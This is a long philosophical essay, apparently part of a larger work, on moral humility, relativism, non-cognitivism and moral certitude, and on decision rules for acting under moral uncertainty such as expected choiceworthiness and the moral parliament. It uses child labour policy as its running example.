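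The reader of reports can sort her own opinions about child labour in the same way. Farooq hired children of ten because they were obedient and easy to control. Another month of reading is unlikely to change the reader's judgement that this was wrong, since she probably won't learn anything about wages or inspectors that would make it acceptable. Her judgement that the country should ban child labour depends on how families and employers would respond and on how much lost income the ban would be worth. She should expect to revise this second judgement, perhaps more than once, and she can do so without becoming less sure that Farooq acted wrongly.

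## Is humility about verdicts a form of relativism?

The reader of reports expects to change her mind about banning child labour, perhaps more than once, but that doesn't make her a relativist. Moral relativism is the view that there is no single true or most justified morality, and she could doubt all her moral verdicts without accepting it. A relativist could also have no doubts about the ban.

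| | Sure about the ban | Unsure about the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Universalist | "One morality is true, and it clearly requires the ban." | "One morality is true, but I can't tell whether it requires the ban." |
| Relativist | "No morality is the true one, but by my society's standards the ban is clearly right." | "It depends on my society's standards, and I can't tell what they imply." |

A relativist can be unsure about right and wrong, because people don't always know how their own society's standards apply. Tax lawyers don't believe in one true tax law for all countries, yet they are often unsure what their own country's law requires. Similarly, the reader's society may care both about children's schooling and about parents' freedom to decide how to feed their families, and may never have had to choose between them. The reader would have to work out what those values imply, and she could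 get it wrong.

The most extreme kind of relativism leaves much less room for moral error. If "right" meant only "I approve of it now", a person could hardly be mistaken about what is right unless she misread her own feelings. Fallibilists think that any of their moral judgements might be mistaken, which requires that there be something to be mistaken about. This kind of relativism therefore makes people less humble.

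Moving towards relativism can even make someone surer of a verdict. Suppose the reader is 70% sure that universalism is true and 30% sure that relativism is. If universalism is true, she is 60% sure that the ban is right. If relativism is true, the answer depends on her society's standards, and she is 90% sure that these support the ban. Her credence that the ban is right is then 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.69. If her credence in universalism falls to 20%, her credence that the ban is right rises to 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.84.

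### Does relativism follow from disagreement, or tolerance from relativism?

People often reason from the fact that moralities differ to the claim that none of them is uniquely true, and then to the claim that everyone should tolerate other people's moralities. Anthropologists can check the first claim. The second is what philosophers call metaethical, meaning that it concerns the nature of morality, and the third is a moral demand.

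Wong (2023), in *Moral Relativism and Pluralism*, defends relativism but agrees that disagreement alone doesn't establish it. People may disagree because they lack evidence, interpret it differently, or believe what suits them. For example, someone who has done well may think people are solely responsible for their own success, because he remembers his struggles better than the help he received. In all these cases, there could still be a single correct answer.

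Tolerance doesn't follow from relativism either. Suppose relativism is true, and the reader's society holds that people ought to stop cruelty to children wherever it happens. By that standard she ought to interfere abroad, and relativism provides no higher standard to override it. Bernard Williams made a related objection in *Morality* (1972) to a relativism he associated with some anthropologists. They said that "right" can only mean "right for a given society", and concluded that it is wrong to interfere with other societies' values. But their conclusion uses "wrong" in a sense that applies to everyone, which they had just ruled out.

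Dworkin (1996), in *Objectivity and Truth*, points out that people who say morality is relative to culture often rely on their own moral conviction that universal claims are imperialistic and disrespectful. They may be right that such claims are disrespectful, but they can't consistently say that everybody should avoid making them while denying that any moral rule holds for everybody.

A universalist can be tolerant without any of these difficulties. She may think the one true morality requires people to respect each other's choices, or she may hesitate to force her view on others because she could be wrong.

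### How David Wong gets from humility to relativism

Wong grew up Chinese American in the Midwest. His mother once told him that she didn't understand the American obsession with happiness, because what mattered most was fulfilling one's responsibilities, above all to one's family. He partly agreed with her, but he also wanted to be free to pursue happiness.

In *Natural Moralities* (2006), Wong introduced the term "moral ambivalence" for the loss of confidence people feel in their own view being uniquely right when they realise that someone who disagrees with them is reasonable. He thinks the two sides in such cases usually share the same values but rank them differently. His 2023 book takes an example from the film *A Great Wall*, in which a girl in China learns about privacy from her Chinese American cousin and objects when her mother opens her letters. Her mother doesn't see why she should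 need permission to find out what is going on in her daughter's life.

A universalist would say at most one of them has the ranking right. Wong thinks we can explain ambivalence better by asking what moralities are for. In his view, they help people cooperate without force and help each person bring some order to conflicting motives. In an interview with Richard Marshall, he compares moralities to bridges. People invented bridges but can't build them any way they like, because a bridge has to carry people across and its builders have to use the materials available. For moralities, the materials are human beings, who are partly selfish and partly concerned for others.

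Wong argues that any adequate morality must therefore meet certain requirements:

- It must tell people to return good for good, because few people will keep cooperating if they get nothing back.
- It must not justify holding some people down with falsehoods, such as the claim that a race is naturally inferior.
- It must value what he calls accommodation, a willingness to stay on constructive terms with people whose moral views differ from one's own.

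The planters' defence of slavery fails the second requirement. But Wong thinks that more than one morality can meet all the requirements, just as engineers can build more than one kind of bridge across the same river. A morality centred on family and community and one centred on individual rights might both pass, and he doubts that any single coherent morality could best express everything people value. He concludes that there is a "bounded plurality" of true moralities, meaning that several moralities are true, but not all.

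This is a much better argument than pointing to disagreement, and it doesn't commit Wong to accepting whatever a society believes. But ambivalence may not support his relativism very strongly, since universalists would also expect to meet reasonable opponents if moral questions are hard. Suppose someone gives relativism and universalism equal credence, and thinks reasonable people would go on disagreeing with probability 0.9 if relativism is true and 0.6 if universalism is. After seeing that they do, she should raise her credence in relativism only from 0.5 to 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.30), or 0.6.

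It is also unclear how many people feel ambivalent. In the experiment on forum users' dilemmas, more than half of the first answers were at the highest level of confidence. Wong's argument can survive this because it rests mainly on the claim that human nature and the functions of morality limit what a good morality can be but don't fully determine it. A universalist will reply that morality isn't only for cooperation. A society could cooperate very well and still be cruel to animals, which don't take part in that cooperation.

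Another problem is whose ranking of values counts. A Confucian family in the United States belongs to a tradition that puts family first and to a society that largely doesn't. Wong told Marshall that people aren't bound by a morality just because they belong to a group, and that each person may combine several influences in her own way. This is realistic, but the more these combinations differ from person to person, the closer Wong comes to saying that each person has her own moral truth, a view he wants to avoid.

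Wong thinks humility is rational because most people have never seriously studied the traditions they reject, so they have little idea whether the people who hold them are worse placed to judge than they are. He also points out that some of Euclid's axioms once seemed to be unshakable truths about physical space, but scientists now treat them as hypotheses with alternatives. He says, however, that studying other traditions could lead someone to universalism rather than relativism. On his account, humility is a reason to investigate, and relativism is one possible conclusion.

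Wong applies the same humility to relativism. The ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi* tells of a frog who is proud to rule a caved-in well until a turtle describes the sea to him. Wong told Marshall that he was "not sure at all" that he had got to the bottom of things himself.

### Is ambivalence really a kind of pluralism?

In *Moral Ambivalence, Relativism, and Pluralism* (*Acta Analytica*, 2016), Arrieta Urtizberea and Vicente accept that moral ambivalence happens but deny that it is evidence for relativism. A relativist comparing two ways of life thinks one is right from our point of view and the other from the point of view of the people who live it. To someone who feels ambivalent, the other way of life also seems right from our own point of view. Arrieta Urtizberea and Vicente call this pluralism, the view that two incompatible courses of action can both be permissible from a single perspective.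 They think Wong is really a pluralist of this kind, like Isaiah Berlin, who believed that there are many real values and that they can conflict.

The difference affects what people may do. Suppose the mother and daughter in the film each have a sound way of ranking closeness and privacy. If pluralism is true, a parent can consider both rankings and conclude that she may either open the letter or leave it alone. If Wong is right, one morality might forbid her to open it while another allows it, and someone who lives by the stricter one would still do wrong by opening it.

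Yong Li replied to them in 2019 that ambivalence doesn't support their kind of pluralism. Li thinks it does support the kind of relativism Wong accepts, but not Wong's further claim that human nature limits which moralities can be true.

Wong's 2023 book doesn't cite either paper, but his definitions in it partly answer the question. He defines a relativist as anyone who denies that there is a single true or most justified morality, and says his own view might be called either a moderate relativism or a strong pluralism, so the dispute is partly about words. But his definition doesn't settle whether an ambivalent person is comparing two moralities or seeing two permissible options within one.

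Neither description fits someone who is simply unsure. A parent who concludes that she may either open the letter or leave it has reached a verdict, and could be very confident of it. A parent who sees the force of both rankings and wonders which is correct is also ambivalent, but she is a universalist who has doubts.

### Judging societies that no one could join

Bernard Williams had some sympathy for a more limited view, which he called the relativism of distance. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* he distinguished real confrontations between outlooks from notional ones. An outlook is a real option for a group if its members already hold it, or could adopt it in their actual circumstances without losing their hold on reality or deceiving themselves on a large scale. Nobody today could live as a Bronze Age chief or a medieval samurai, so our confrontation with their outlooks is only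 notional. Williams thought people can see how such an outlook conflicts with their own and still find little point in calling it right or wrong.

He allowed that justice might be an exception. People in past societies also asked whether their rulers' power was fair, so we may be able to call ancient slavery unjust without judging those societies by a question they didn't ask.

Williams's relativism of distance gives the reader no reason to withhold judgement about child labour in Bangladesh. Williams thought that the confrontations between today's societies are all real, because these societies already affect one another. For example, Farooq's factory sold clothes to foreign buyers, and children lost their jobs because of an American bill.

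The relativism of distance isn't a kind of humility either. Someone who holds this view refuses to say whether the samurai's way of life was wrong because she doesn't think the question is worth asking, not because she worries about getting the answer wrong.

Ordinary people also seem less willing to call someone mistaken when that person's way of life is very different from theirs. In *Folk Moral Relativism* (2011), Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues described acts such as a man killing his child because he found the child unattractive. They asked students to imagine that a classmate thought the act was wrong and someone else thought it was permissible. The other judge was a second classmate, a member of an isolated warrior society, or an extraterrestrial whose main aim was to increase the number of pentagons in the universe. The students rated how far they agreed that at least one of the two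 judges must be wrong.

Sarkissian and colleagues asked participants whether at least one of two people who disagree about a moral question must be wrong. Participants mostly agreed when both people were classmates, agreed less when one belonged to a warrior society, and agreed least when one was an extraterrestrial. The researchers concluded that people have no fixed commitment to universal moral truth. People seem to become more relativist as they consider more unfamiliar points of view.

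Lance Bush and David Moss argued in 2020 that most participants don't interpret these questions as researchers intend. For example, a student may deny that the extraterrestrial "must be wrong" because she doubts that it understands what killing a child means, or because she doesn't blame it for its opinion. In either case, she could still believe that the killing is wrong everywhere.

People still give relativist answers when the questions are better. Thomas Pölzler and Jennifer Cole Wright designed a survey in 2020 to avoid such misunderstandings, and most of their participants still denied that there are objective truths about most moral issues. In the same year, Alisabeth Ayars and Shaun Nichols found that people treat agreement as evidence. People are more likely to think a moral claim is universally true if nearly everyone accepts it, and only relatively true if opinion is divided. This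 might partly explain the earlier results, since imagining a warrior society or an extraterrestrial may remind people that not everyone agrees.

These studies measure what people believe about morality, and those beliefs could be mistaken. But the studies suggest that learning about distant cultures could make some people more relativist without making them less sure of how they should treat their own children.

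### When is it true that there is no right answer?

Dworkin thinks that someone who still can't decide about the ban after a month of reading is entitled to say only that she doesn't know, not that there is no right answer. She can be uncertain by default, if she has considered the arguments and neither side convinces her. The claim that there is no right answer is a third position, alongside "the ban is right" and "the ban is wrong", and it needs just as much support. Dworkin says that she would need a reason to think that no reasons settle the matter, and that failing to find reasons that settle it is not enough.

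Whether a person is unsure of the right answer or believes there isn't one affects what she should do next. Dworkin's example is the Catholic Church's argument that even people who are unsure whether a fetus is a person should oppose abortion, because abortion would be terrible if the fetus turned out to be one. This argument can't persuade someone who is convinced that there is no right answer about the fetus, since on her view it couldn't turn out to be a person. Similarly, a minister who is unsure how to weigh schooling against hunger has a reason to keep thinking and to avoid the worst possible mistakes, but more thinking can't find the right way to weigh them if there isn't one.

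Sometimes people have a good reason to say that a question has no answer. Dworkin imagines critics of wine snobbery who say it is neither true nor false that one wine is nobler than another. They base this on a view about art, that music can be noble and wine can't. In the case of the child who herds the family's goats before school, the reason is that no single extra minute of work seems to turn chores into child labour.

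If philosophers have searched for centuries for the correct way to weigh two goods and found nothing, that can be good evidence that there is no correct way. Similarly, finding no proof in an archive made it less likely that the plan to pay poor families was good. But the strength of this evidence depends on how likely the philosophers were to find the answer if there was one, so we can't assume there is no answer just because they haven't found it.

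Wong tries to give the kind of argument that Dworkin demands, but he concludes that several answers can be right, each within its own morality. Dworkin would add that Wong's premises can't be neutral. He held that no argument can settle what morality demands without assuming something about what morality is or is for, and that such assumptions are themselves moral. In *Truth in Morals*, a chapter of *Justice for Hedgehogs* (2011), he admits that few philosophers accept this. Many think they can ask whether there are any moral truths without taking sides on a moral question.

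### Can someone be half sure if moral judgements are attitudes?

Some of the philosophers whom Dworkin criticises think that moral judgements don't describe anything. A. J. Ayer, for example, held that a person who calls tax cheating wrong is in effect shouting "Boo" at it. This kind of view is called non-cognitivism, and the matching theory of what moral words mean is usually called expressivism. Supporters of later, more sophisticated versions still hold that moral judgements are mainly attitudes, more like desires or plans than beliefs. A non-cognitivist need not be a relativist, and can condemn cruelty everywhere as strongly as anyone else, but it is harder to explain how a non-cognitivist can be unsure about a moral question.

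Michael Smith presented the problem in 2002. Moral judgements can vary both in how certain a person is and in how much she thinks the matter is important. *Against the Being For Account of Normative Certitude* (Bykvist and Olson, 2012) gives the example of someone who is very sure that not paying taxes is a minor wrong, and less sure that eating factory-farmed chicken is a major one. If these judgements are beliefs, she has a high credence in a small wrong and a lower credence in a large one. If they are desires, each seems to have only one strength, which can't represent both certainty and importance.

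Suppose the reader's reluctance to buy a shirt made by children has a strength of 10. She might be 10% sure that buying it is a wrong of size 100, or 50% sure that it is a wrong of size 20. Multiplying the two numbers gives 10 in both cases, so nobody could tell from the strength of her reluctance which she thinks. How easily she would change her mind doesn't show how sure she is either, because a person may be very sure of something today and drop it when she reads tomorrow's newspaper.

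James Lenman suggested in 2003 that a person who wonders whether an act is wrong is wondering whether an improved version of herself, perhaps cleverer and better informed, would disapprove of it. Her certainty that the act is wrong is then her confidence that this improved self would disapprove, and the importance of the wrong is how strongly that self would disapprove. But she could be certain that her improved self would disapprove and still doubt whether that self was right, and Lenman's account doesn't allow for this doubt.

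Michael Ridge tried to include it in 2007 by making certainty also depend on how strongly a person wants to follow such an adviser, compared with her other desires. Bykvist and Olson answered in 2009 that people would then become less sure of their moral views whenever they fell in love, because their other desires would have grown. If Ridge measured the desire on its own instead, people would lose their moral certainty whenever they became depressed.

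Andrew Sepielli explains moral judgment with two attitudes, blaming and being *for* blaming. On his account, to think that murder is wrong is to be for blaming people for it. How strongly a person is for blaming reflects how certain she is that the act is wrong, and how severe the blame is reflects how wrong she thinks it is. Someone who is very sure that tax evasion is a minor wrong is strongly for blaming people mildly for it.

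This does separate certainty from importance, but Bykvist and Olson raise several objections. A depressed person may care less about blaming or praising anyone without becoming less sure of what is right. A utilitarian, who wants to produce the most happiness, may be certain that murder is wrong and still oppose blaming murderers if she thinks blame makes people unhappier. People can also be more certain that 2 + 2 = 4 than that an act is wrong, and it is hard to see how to compare the strength of a belief with the strength of such a different attitude.

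John Eriksson and Ragnar Francén Olinder suggested in 2016 that some moral doubt is like hesitating over whether to call a man with thinning hair bald. But someone who hesitates over the word may know exactly how much hair the man has, and she doesn't think she is missing some further truth. People who wonder whether they must give most of their money to charity usually do think they might be missing something. In *Non-Cognitivism and Fundamental Moral Certitude* (2017), Bykvist and Olson reject this account and another by Eriksson and Francén Olinder.

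Nicholas Makins argued in 2021 that doubt could consist in conflicting attitudes towards the same thing. This fits Theisen's finding that many people describe their moral doubt as ambivalence. But someone can be sure that a ban is right and still have mixed feelings about it, for example because a widow will lose her son's wages.

Ridge has since given up his earlier account for a simpler one. A pedestrian shows how sure she is that drivers will stop at a red light by what she is willing to risk on it, and this depends on her choices as a whole, not on the strength of any single mental state. Ridge argues that non-cognitivists can adopt whatever account of credence works for factual beliefs and apply it to moral judgements. This seems the most promising reply, because it lets people compare their certainty about arithmetic with their certainty about murder. Talk of betting on a moral claim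 is still odd, though, because nobody can check who has won. *Quasi-realism and normative certitude* (Bykvist, Björkholm and Olson, 2020) continues to describe degrees of moral certainty as a difficult challenge for non-cognitivists.

Even if all these replies fail, universalism doesn't follow. The easiest way to make sense of moral doubt is to treat moral judgements as beliefs, which can be true or false, and relativists can do this too. A relativist who is unsure what her society's standards imply can still hold beliefs about them with more or less confidence.

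The distinction between the two kinds of view may also matter less than it seems. Some philosophers hold that moral facts are just ordinary facts described in different words. Critics often say this makes them relativists, because two people who contradict each other could both be right. Streumer argues in *Quasi-Realism for Realists* (2025) that these philosophers can answer by copying moves expressivists already make, and that the remaining difference between the two groups is unimportant.

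### Can someone be sure that there is a moral truth and not know what it is?

The doubtful universalist says that one morality is true and that she can't tell what it requires. Lukas Gloor argues in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* that moral uncertainty and confident moral realism don't go together. He uses "moral realism" for the view that there is a moral truth independent of what anyone thinks, and that it answers even contested questions, such as whether it is good to create more happy people. He asks how someone who can't see clearly what this truth is can be confident that it exists.

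She might point to judgements that seem self-evident, such as that torturing children is wrong. Gloor accepts that these are clear but doesn't think they are evidence that the contested questions have answers too. She might also say that someone who sees a big grey shape behind some bushes can be sure it is an animal without knowing whether it is an elephant or a hippo. Similarly, the first chemists and mathematicians could perhaps tell that there was something to discover long before they understood it. Gloor replies that chemistry and mathematics have rigorous methods that nearly everyone in the field accepts. Moral philosophers have no agreed method for settling their disputes, so there may be nothing more definite for them to discover.

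Gloor seems right that someone who is unsure of the answers to moral questions should have some doubt about whether all of those answers exist. People can be sure that a question has an answer nobody will ever find, such as how many children were working in Dhaka at noon on a given day in 1850, but they agree about what would make an answer to that question true. They don't agree about this for the hardest moral questions. This is not a reason to give up universalism, since she could still think it much more likely than not. She could also be sure that some moral questions have answers, such as whether Farooq wronged the children he hired, and less sure whether there is a correct rate at which a year of school makes up for a season of short meals.

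Gloor thinks people who reject realism can still be unsure about their idealized values, meaning what they would value if they were perfectly wise and informed. To illustrate, he imagines someone with unlimited time and excellent advice, who can even find out what she would have believed if she had come across the same arguments in a different order.

The reader might reach the same values whatever she read first, in which case there is something for her to discover, and she can be right or wrong about it now. But she might permanently support a ban if she began with the reports on schools, and permanently oppose it if she began with the reports on hunger. Gloor would say that her values are under-defined. If no universal moral truth settles the question either, then her remaining doubt isn't ignorance, and she will have to decide whether to become someone who supports the ban or someone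 who opposes it.

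## How should one choose when unsure which moral view is right?

Catholic confessors in the seventeenth century needed a rule for acting in moral doubt, such as when theologians disagreed about whether a merchant could charge interest on a loan. In 1577, the Spanish friar Bartolomé de Medina had taught that people may act on a probable opinion even if the opposite opinion is more probable. "Probable" meant roughly that good arguments or respected authorities supported it. Many Jesuits accepted this lenient rule or something close to it. The Jansenists, a strict movement within the Church, ruled out any act that carried even a small risk of being wrong. Blaise Pascal took their side in his *Provincial Letters* of 1656 and 1657, and mocked confessors who could find an author to permit almost anything.

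None of these rules takes account of how serious a wrong might be. The Jansenist rule can also forbid every option. If there is some chance that keeping a promise is wrong and some chance that breaking it is wrong, the rule forbids both.

Philosophers returned to the subject in the 1970s and 1980s, when several asked whether people who are unsure if abortion is wrong should avoid it to be safe. Ted Lockhart's 2000 book extended the question to decisions in general. Twenty years later, MacAskill and colleagues still counted only one modern book and fewer than twenty articles that dealt with it at length. Some philosophers reject the question because they think a person's moral doubts don't affect what she ought to do. Others have proposed several rules for choosing, which often conflict.

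### Three policies and three moral views

Suppose the reader of reports is now a minister and knows exactly what each of three policies would do. If she leaves child labour alone, poor families will have enough to eat and their children will keep working. If she pays families to send their children to school, most of the children will go, at some cost to taxpayers. If she bans child labour, all the children will stop working, but many families will go hungry for part of the year.

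She is unsure which of three moral views is right. On the welfare view, only people's overall well-being matters. On the rights view, a state that lets employers hire children seriously wrongs them. On the equality view, the aim is to give poor children the same chances as rich ones. The table shows each policy's choiceworthiness on each view, meaning how strongly that view supports the policy.

| Policy | Welfare view (credence 0.40) | Rights view (0.35) | Equality view (0.25) | Expected choiceworthiness |
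|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave child labour alone | 10 | −20 | 0 | −3.00 |
| Pay families | 9 | 8 | 7 | 8.15 |
| Ban child labour | 0 | 10 | 10 | 6.00 |

The simplest rule is to follow the view one thinks most likely to be right, which philosophers call My Favourite Theory. The minister's favourite is the welfare view, so she would leave child labour alone, despite being 60% sure that this isn't the best policy and 35% sure that it is a terrible one.

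What the rule recommends also depends on how she counts her views. Suppose she notices that the welfare view has two versions, one in which only people alive today matter and one in which future people matter too, and gives each a credence of 0.20. The rights view is now her favourite, so under the rule she should ban child labour, although she hasn't changed her mind about anything. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defended the rule in 2014, proposed counting two versions as one view only if they could never differ on what to do. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person who divides views this finely may find that her favourite has less than 1% of her credence.

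My Favourite Option is the rule of choosing the option most likely to be right. It favours the ban, which is best on both the rights view and the equality view and so has a 0.60 chance of being right. Paying families has no chance of being right, because on each view some other policy is slightly better. The doctor Jill was in the same position with drug A, which was certain not to be the best drug but was obviously the one to give.

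The Borda rule, which MacAskill adapted from a method of counting votes, uses each view's whole ranking. A policy's score on a view is the number of policies it beats minus the number that beat it, so with three policies the scores are 2, 0 and −2. Weighting the scores by the minister's credences gives:

- leave alone: 0.40 × 2 + 0.35 × (−2) + 0.25 × (−2) = −0.4
- pay families: 0
- ban: 0.40 × (−2) + 0.35 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.4

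The ban wins again. The rule is useful for moral views that rank options without measuring how far apart they are, but here it doesn't reflect that paying families is nearly the best policy on every view. The result also depends on how the minister describes her options. Suppose she lists payments by bank transfer and payments in cash separately, and transfers are slightly better on all three views. With four policies the scores are 3, 1, −1 and −3, so bank transfers get 1.0 and the ban gets 0.6. Paying families now wins, only because she divided one policy into two.

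Maximising expected choiceworthiness means multiplying a policy's score on each view by the credence in that view, adding the results, and choosing the policy with the highest total. For paying families, the total is 0.40 × 9 + 0.35 × 8 + 0.25 × 7 = 8.15, the highest of the three. The main argument for the rule is that people should treat moral doubt like doubt about facts. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, points out that nobody uses one decision theory for the weather and another for elections. The rule also accounts for the stakes. Just as a driver who almost certainly won't crash still wears a seat belt, a minister who is only 35% sure of the rights view still has good reason to avoid what would be a terrible wrong if that view were true.

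### Can anyone compare scores on different moral views?

The calculation assumes that one point on the rights view is worth the same as one point on the welfare view. On the rights view, the gap between paying families and leaving child labour alone is fourteen times the gap between the ban and paying families. Scores of −100, 40 and 50 express this ratio as well as −20, 8 and 10 do, just as Fahrenheit and Celsius can both express how much warmer one day was than another. But if the minister multiplies the rights view's scores by five, the ban's expected choiceworthiness rises to 20, above the 19.35 for paying families. With any multiplier above about 4.1, she would choose the ban.

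Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, compares the problem to finding an exchange rate between currencies. The obvious rate is sometimes bad. Total utilitarians want to increase the sum of well-being, and average utilitarians want to increase the average. In a country of 50 million, making a thousand people better off by one unit each adds 1,000 to the total and 0.00002 to the average. If a unit counts the same on both views, the average view will hardly ever affect a decision, but any other rate seems arbitrary.

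One response is to look for something that the competing views value equally. Suppose one person thinks that only welfare matters and another thinks that beauty matters too. They may still agree about how much a unit of welfare is worth, and anyone undecided between their views can use that unit to compare them. This works only when views overlap, and the rights view and the welfare view may share nothing that could serve as a unit. Even when views do overlap, the comparison can depend on which unit is chosen. Suppose that on the equality view a meal matters three times as much if it goes to a poor child as if it goes to a rich one, and on the welfare view the two meals matter equally. If the minister assumes that both views value the poor child's meal equally, the rich child's meal counts for a third as much on the equality view as on the welfare view. If she assumes instead that they value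 the rich child's meal equally, the poor child's meal counts for three times as much on the equality view.

MacAskill and colleagues think that many moral theories place options on a single scale of choiceworthiness, which exists independently of any particular theory. On this view, the minister is unsure where each policy belongs on that scale. It isn't obvious that rival theories share a scale, or that followers of Kant, who ask whether an act is permissible, use one at all. The proposal also treats the rights view and a copy of it with every value multiplied by five as different theories. Both rank every policy in the same order and rest on the same reasons, so it is hard to see what could count as evidence for one over the other.

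If the minister divides her credence of 0.35 equally between these two versions, the average multiplier is three, and the option of paying families wins by 13.75 to 13.00. But if she gives 99% of the 0.35 to the original version and the other 1%, a credence of only 0.0035, to a version a thousand times as strong, the ban wins by about 41 to 36.

A third approach is to give every view an influence proportional to its credence. Lockhart suggested adjusting the scores so that the gap between the best and worst available options is the same on every view. In 2020, Owen Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Toby Ord proposed equalising the variance instead, a measure of how widely a view's scores are spread. If the minister does this for her three policies, paying families gets 0.54, the ban gets −0.03 and leaving child labour alone gets −0.51. Multiplying the rights view's scores by five doesn't change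 these results, because the adjustment cancels it out.

Adjusting the scores this way also removes real differences in what is at stake. In *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, Baker (2024) imagines someone undecided between Peter Singer's very demanding view of what the rich owe the poor and Dudeism, a tongue-in-cheek religion based on the film *The Big Lebowski*, whose main teaching is to take it easy. If they give the two views equal credence, equalising the variance gives both the same influence over how they spend their money, even though much more is at stake on Singer's view. It is also unclear which options the minister should use to adjust the scores. If she uses only the options in front of her, the exchange rate between views will change from one decision to the next. If she uses every possible option, there are infinitely many, so she needs a way to weight them before she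 can calculate a variance, and nobody has found an obviously right one.

### What happens if you refuse to compare

Gustafsson once found My Favourite Theory attractive partly because it needs no comparisons between views. He gave it up in 2022, arguing against it with an example about learning.

Suppose the minister is evenly divided between two moral views. A philosopher is about to publish an argument that will make her 60% sure of one of them, but she doesn't know which. She will then have to choose between a compromise and a bold policy that is best according to the view the argument supports.

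| | Bold policy | Compromise |
|---|---|---|
| On the view the argument supports | 5 | 4 |
| On the other view | 1 | 4 |

If she follows her favourite theory, she will choose the bold policy whichever view the argument supports. Suppose that one of the two views, say the welfare view, is right. There is a 60% chance that the argument will support it and a 40% chance that it will support the rival view. On the welfare view, planning to choose the bold policy is therefore worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, and planning to compromise is worth 4. The calculation is the same for the rival view. So by following her favourite theory, she adopts a plan that is worse on both of the views she takes seriously. Gustafsson gets this result without comparing points on one view with points on the other.

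My Favourite Option, the Borda rule and equalising the variance fail in the same way, because each favours the more likely view when there are only two options. If the minister can compare the views, and a point counts equally on both, she can avoid the mistake by maximising expected choiceworthiness. Once the argument appears, the bold policy has an expected choiceworthiness of 3.4 and the compromise has 4, so she chooses the compromise.

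Oddly, the policies on offer in this example depend on which view the argument supports, but Gustafsson constructs a more complicated case without this feature. He also considers whether the minister could make a plan at the start and stick to it. She would then have to ignore the argument when it came out, which would not be conscientious, and it is unclear why the plan she made on Monday should bind her on Friday. His objection is serious for anyone who hoped to avoid comparisons altogether, but it doesn't provide a way to make them.

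### Can a view you almost certainly reject decide everything?

The minister's 0.0035 credence in a very strong version of the rights view was enough to change her policy. Baker argues that this is a general problem for the expected choiceworthiness rule and gives an example with a much smaller credence.

| Option | Moderate view (credence 0.99999) | Extreme view (credence 0.00001) | Expected choiceworthiness |
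|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | about 10 |
| B | 5 | 1,000,000 | about 15 |

Under the rule of maximizing expected choiceworthiness, someone who is 99.999% sure that A is better should still choose B if the stakes are high enough on the view that favors B. Philosophers call this fanaticism. Infinite stakes create a worse problem. If an act is infinitely good on one view and infinitely bad on another, and a person gives both views some credence, the act's expected choiceworthiness is undefined. Infinite stakes are a realistic concern in ethics, since one natural way to represent an absolute ban on murder is to treat murder as infinitely bad.

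MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reply that the same problem arises when we are unsure about facts. A stranger may promise you an astronomical reward for your wallet, and if you give his promise any credence, the expected value of handing over the wallet may be enormous. They think whatever solves the problem for facts will probably solve it for morality too.

Baker doubts this, because the usual solutions work less well for morality. One such solution is to deny that anything can be good or bad beyond some limit. This is plausible for money, since a second billion does less for a person than the first. But many people think saving a child matters just as much no matter how many others the rescuer has already saved. A person who gives this opinion any credence can't assume that moral stakes have a limit.

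Another solution is for the minister to be cautious about risk by converting each score into a number that rises more and more slowly and never exceeds 100. In Baker's example, A then gets about 9.97 and B gets about 5, so she chooses A. But the conversion also nearly erases some large differences that should matter. Suppose she is 49% sure of a view on which one policy is better by 100,000, and 51% sure of a view on which another is better by 10,000. Both numbers become almost exactly 100, so she chooses the policy with the smaller stakes because the view that favors it is two percentage points more likely to be right.

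She may be able to ignore the stranger's offer because she knows he is lying about his reward, but it is much harder to know that there are no absolute prohibitions, when Kant and other serious philosophers have believed in them. The stranger's story also explains his behaviour less well than the theory that he wants the wallet, whereas the rights view multiplied by a thousand explains everything that the original does. She could instead ignore any probability below some threshold, but small risks add up, so someone who ignores each of them can end up almost certain to cause a disaster.

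There are also arguments for letting tiny chances decide. Suppose the minister can either improve the life of one person, chosen at random from a million, or take a one in a million chance of improving everyone's life by slightly more. Each person has the same chance of benefiting either way and would benefit more from the gamble, so everyone has reason to prefer it. Yet choosing the gamble means giving up a certain benefit to one person for an option that will almost certainly help no one.

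Baker concludes that fanaticism makes the expected choiceworthiness rule much less plausible than its rivals. But several rivals have the flaw Gustafsson found. The minister might also be unsure whether to be cautious about moral risks, or which rule to follow, and would then seem to need another rule for that doubt, and so on. Brian Weatherson considers this regress fatal to the whole project. Andrew Sepielli thinks it can still be more rational to allow for some of one's doubts than for none. In 2021 Philip Trammell showed that, under fairly strong assumptions, the competing rules converge as a person accounts for more and more levels of doubt.

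### Letting moral views bargain

Nick Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?*, proposed a different model, which he was developing with Toby Ord. The minister imagines a parliament in which each moral view has delegates in proportion to her credence in it. The delegates bargain and vote, and she does whatever they decide.

Of 100 delegates, 60 would represent the rights and equality views. They could pass the ban and ignore the welfare delegates. To prevent this, Bostrom has the delegates believe that the parliament will choose by lottery, with each policy's chance equal to its share of the vote, though in fact the policy with the most votes always wins. If every delegate votes for their favourite policy, they all expect a 40% chance of leaving child labour alone and a 60% chance of a ban. The table compares this lottery with an agreement to pay families.

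| View | Value of the lottery | Value of paying families |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare | 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4 | 9 |
| Rights | 0.4 × (−20) + 0.6 × 10 = −2 | 8 |
| Equality | 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 7 |

All the delegates prefer paying families, so they can agree on it. The numbers in each row come from a single view, so the result doesn't depend on comparisons between views. For example, multiplying the rights view's scores by five turns −2 and 8 into −10 and 40, but its delegates still want the agreement.

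Delegates can also trade across issues. In Bostrom's example, someone is 90% sure of egoism, the view that he should pursue only his own interests, and 10% sure of total utilitarianism. The utilitarian delegates might concede nearly every other issue in return for a donation to research on preventing human extinction. Bostrom said the parliament metaphor seemed roughly right but left much unsettled, including how the delegates would bargain.

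Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, fill in some of the detail but imagine a market instead of a parliament. Each moral view has a representative, who owns a share of the person's resources equal to that person's credence in the view. Representatives spend their shares as they like and make a deal only if it benefits both sides.

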